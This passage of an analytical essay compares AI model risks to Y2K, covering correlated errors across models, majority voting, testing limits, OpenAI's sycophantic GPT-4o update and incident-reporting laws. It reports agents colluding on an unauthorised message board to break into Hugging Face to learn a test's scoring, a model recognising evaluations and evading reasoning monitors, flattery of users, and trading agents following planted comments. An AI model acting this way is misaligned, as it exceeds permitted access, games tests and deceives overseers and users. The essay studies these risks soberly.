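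Others treat Y2K as a lesson about fear. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026), a November column, advises the United States to modernise, but safely. *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026) is more explicit. Willies accepts that the bug was real, but thinks fear of it caused a spending frenzy and that companies now make money from anxiety about AI in the same way. He is partly right about the 1990s, when some suppliers sold unnecessary Y2K upgrades. But the Y2K sceptics had evidence that is hard to get for AI. Anderson could call Cambridge's faults harmless because more than 150 departments and colleges had checked their equipment.

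In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Noonan drew the reverse lesson in November 2023, just after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive. She wanted people to treat AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". That assumes Y2K wasn't real, which even its main critics did not believe.

Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, argues that Y2K showed how much daily life depended on computers that most people never saw, and how a standard adopted to save money could cause trouble decades later. He leaves aside the argument about doomsday and asks which harmless-looking technical standards of today might do the same in thirty years, as banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry take up AI. This is the most convincing of the comparisons because it requires only that people depend on AI as they did on those computers, not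 that the flaws be alike. It is less useful as a guide to repairs, because someone chose the two-digit year and wrote it into a standard, while many faults in AI models are side effects of training that nobody chose.

### No line of code to search for

A Y2K programmer could search a program for names like YYMMDD, but flaws in a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can't be found that way. The model calculates with billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training it on huge amounts of text. A tendency to flatter people, or to misread a certain kind of contract, comes from many weights acting together. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns inside a model, but they can't produce a full list of what it will get wrong. An owner also can't rule out systems the way Kraft did when it set aside 749 controllers because they never used dates.

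All copies of an AI model have the same weights, so finding a flaw in one reveals something about every copy, as it did with clock chips. But the copies may not all fail in the same way. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point out that the behaviour of an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as running programs) also depends on its instructions, memory, tools and past interactions. One company might run into a flaw every day while another, using the same model for different work, never sees it.

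### Do models from different companies fail together?

The Y2K flaw spread partly through copied products and partly through a habit that programmers shared. AI models from different developers may similarly share flaws even though they aren't copies of one another. A company worried about relying on copies of one model can buy another from a different developer, as a backup or to check the first one's work, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

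*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

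Some of this agreement is less worrying than it sounds. People tend to choose some of the same wrong answers too. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that answer correctly will also appear to share an error. This would exaggerate the result most for the best models.

Tieman and Markou allowed for tempting answers. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, five times each, and used the other models' answers to estimate how often any two would share a wrong answer by chance. They also counted cases where only one of the two was wrong, which Kim and colleagues had left out of their main measure. Their score is

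(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If chance would give 20 percent and two models reach 30 percent, the score is 0.125.

They then asked whether anything about two models could predict their score. For this they used file compression. If C(x) is the compressed length of one model's answer, C(y) that of another's, and C(xy) that of both together, the distance between them is

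(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If two answers compress to 1,000 bytes each on their own and to 1,400 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.4. The more patterns they share, the smaller the distance. After removing the effect of using the same characters, Tieman and Markou found an average shared-failure score of 0.167 among the most similar models and 0.086 among the most different. Choosing unlike models therefore roughly halved the shared failures but did not eliminate them. When the models were compared by the meaning of their answers instead, the score barely changed (0.141 to 0.139), so a buyer can't conclude that two models are independent because they seem to say different things. The compression distance is also only a rough guide, since its rank correlation with shared failures is about −0.22 after accounting for the models' ability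 and the meaning of their answers.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports much closer agreement, but the number is misleading. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the chances of 568 events that had already been decided, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the same outcome goes into both models' errors. Suppose two people write down random numbers between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses a variance of 0.083, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. Two random guessers would do about the same as Spiro's models. (He compares his figure with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier work.)

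### Does a second opinion help?

Engineers can try to overcome shared errors by having several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, on average. Weak models must have lowered the vote's accuracy, but they can't explain the whole shortfall, because a majority of 15 models with independent errors would be right about 98 percent of the time even if each model were right only 75 percent of the time.

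The results were better for software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people wrote the same missile-defence program separately but still made many of the same mistakes. In the repeat, AI agents from several companies wrote the program in three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 versions that passed a first check on a million random cases each. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

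Voting still reduced the failures. A single version failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, while a group of three, deciding by majority, failed on an average of 131. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on fewer than one. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures. The other 5,452, nearly a third, must have averaged about 415 failures each, slightly more than a single version, presumably because two of the three versions had the same fault. An owner picking three versions would not know in advance which kind of group they had.

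Better models may not solve this. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading decisions and took out the part of each response that simply moved the price towards the true value. What remained was more alike among the more capable models. If the remaining parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N models is

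(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010. Some of these responses may have been sensible reactions to other information rather than mistakes. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Kim and colleagues did find a company effect, but they compared far more pairs of models.

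The same researchers then built simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. With ordinary market commentary, adding more copies brought prices closer to the true value. But when every copy read the same eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, adding more copies pushed prices further from the true value, and the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Each copy received the same trigger at the same time, much as programs with the Y2K flaw in the same time zone all reached midnight together. The comments told the copies to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they followed bad instructions. It also used small or older models and only three runs of each market.

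Two reviews of AI risk give the same warning more generally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the few models many industries rely on are single points of failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model are likely to share blind spots and so be worse at correcting each other. The experiments support both warnings, but they also show that a second model from a different source is often worth having. Such a model is more useful than a backup system of the same design was against the Y2K problem, but less useful than a method that doesn't rely on AI.

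### Testing without a date

Someone testing an AI model has to guess what might set off a flaw. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 typical conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their chances by deliberately trying difficult questions, but they still have to think of the right ones.

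A payroll program also couldn't tell a test from the real new year, but AI models sometimes can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but a good result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

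### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a faulty model at short notice. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging their anger or endorsing rash decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began bringing back the previous version the next day. Restoring it fully took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, though not all of them would have used the new version in those few days.

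OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had passed its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because the other results were good. The laboratory in Sheffield had made a similar mistake when it trusted its Y2K testing over a nurse who said the results looked wrong. The Sheffield error lasted 20 weeks and the flattery only five days, partly because users could see the flattery for themselves and complained about it in public, whereas a pregnant woman couldn't tell that her risk score was too low.

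The update also shows how a change meant to improve a model can make it worse in other ways. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Y2K repairs also caused new faults, like the one in the Pentagon's satellite system, but a programmer could usually see which lines had changed. Retraining a model can alter all of its weights, so its developer has to test it again for behaviour that nobody meant to change.

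### Withdrawing a model from its users

Y2K suppliers could not replace a product for everyone within a day, as OpenAI can. CyberCash, for example, could not make shops install its free upgrade. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can install the remedy itself. The lead-time condition then requires almost no time for passing on the news and applying the remedy. The developer still has to notice the problem and work out what to do about it.

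Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o worked because that version did not have the same problem, or had much less of it. This would not have worked for Y2K, since earlier versions of a program also had two-digit years. Nor would it work for a flaw that had been in several generations of an AI model before anyone discovered it. The developer could then only switch the model off or restrict what it did while looking for a repair.

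Central control also creates risks. A company can remove a flaw from every copy of a model in a day, but it can introduce one just as quickly, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Releasing an update to a few users first gives partial protection, much as New Zealand's earlier midnight let other countries watch for failures before their own. OpenAI had done this with GPT-4o, but it was measuring whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Switching off a hosted model can also stop work simultaneously at every business that depends on it.

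None of this applies to models that people have downloaded. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it, and may not know who has the old one. Owners of these copies are in much the same position as the shops with CyberCash's software. Their one advantage is that a bad update can't affect them until they install it.

### When the copies work together

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents together broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test in which they were supposedly isolated from one another. No group of Y2K programs could have done this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them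 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

A backup of the same design doesn't protect against a shared flaw, but the two units of a Y2K system at least failed separately when the date arrived. These agents could share what they found, so one agent's discovery became available to hundreds more. Agents added to check on the others might therefore join them, unless the checkers have no contact with them or work differently.

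About 500 of the agents, roughly 40 percent, did not join. Knowing why would be useful, because the reason might be their instructions or tasks, which are far easier to change than weights. The test was designed to bring out hacking skills, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work. It is better evidence that testers cannot assume agents will act independently just because someone has tried to keep them apart.

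### Which Y2K practices work without a date?

Companies defending themselves against AI have begun to copy parts of the Y2K effort, according to AEI's *Corporate America's AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s Y2K* (2026). Several of those practices never depended on Y2K's fixed date, and by late 2026 laws required limited forms of some of them.

The inventory is the easiest Y2K measure to apply to AI models. If a model has a serious flaw, the organizations using it need to know where they use it, including inside software they bought from someone else. An OMB memorandum of April 2025 directs US federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Since January 2025, an EU law on digital resilience has required banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with outside technology suppliers, which would normally include contracts for hosted AI models. But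 a list of uses or contracts may not identify which version of which model is running. It also goes out of date faster than a Y2K inventory did, because a supplier can change the model behind a product without the customer doing anything.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, lacks the main protection of the 1998 Y2K act, under which a customer who sued generally could not use a supplier's labelled warning as evidence. The California law does protect certain employees who report serious dangers, and it exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests. One argument for adding a protection like the 1998 act's is that a developer that admits a flaw early may give its customers time to prepare. The argument against it is stronger than it was in 1998, because two-digit years were an old habit that almost the whole industry shared, while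 an AI developer made the model and decided when to release it. Congress also had a natural point at which to end the Y2K protection, whereas lawmakers would have to choose one for AI.

Independent checks of AI models have been mostly voluntary. California requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. A European code of practice from July 2025 goes further and commits the companies that sign it to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Even the companies that signed have more control over what an outsider sees than a bank had in 1999, when inspectors could use legal powers to examine it and could lower its rating. Outside checks of AI models are also harder to do well than checks of Y2K work, where inspectors knew which dates to ask about.

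Manual fallbacks carry over well, since a hospital that can read scans without its AI system doesn't have to know why the system has failed. Under the OMB memorandum, agencies should have a suitable fail-safe, where practicable, for uses of AI with serious effects on people. The European law requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function, but a plan to leave over several months doesn't ensure that a firm could work without the supplier tomorrow. Not knowing the date of a failure matters more here than for the other practices, because nobody will pay for standby staff all year. More realistically, organizations could switch the AI off for a few hours from time to time and have people do the work, which would also stop them from forgetting how.

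Governments have done the most on incident reporting. The California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour limit, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. The President's Council never had the power to impose such duties on private companies.

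But they cover only the worst cases. California's definition is mainly about deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe, so the flattering GPT-4o would probably not have counted. Believable wrong answers that nobody has yet linked to an injury, as the Sheffield error appeared to be for 20 weeks, would probably not count either. The reports also go to the state, which will publish only an anonymous summary once a year, starting in 2027. Bell Bay was two hours behind Tiwai Point, so a telephone call could in principle have warned it. A company whose AI model has just failed elsewhere might have to wait months for the summary, which would not name the model.
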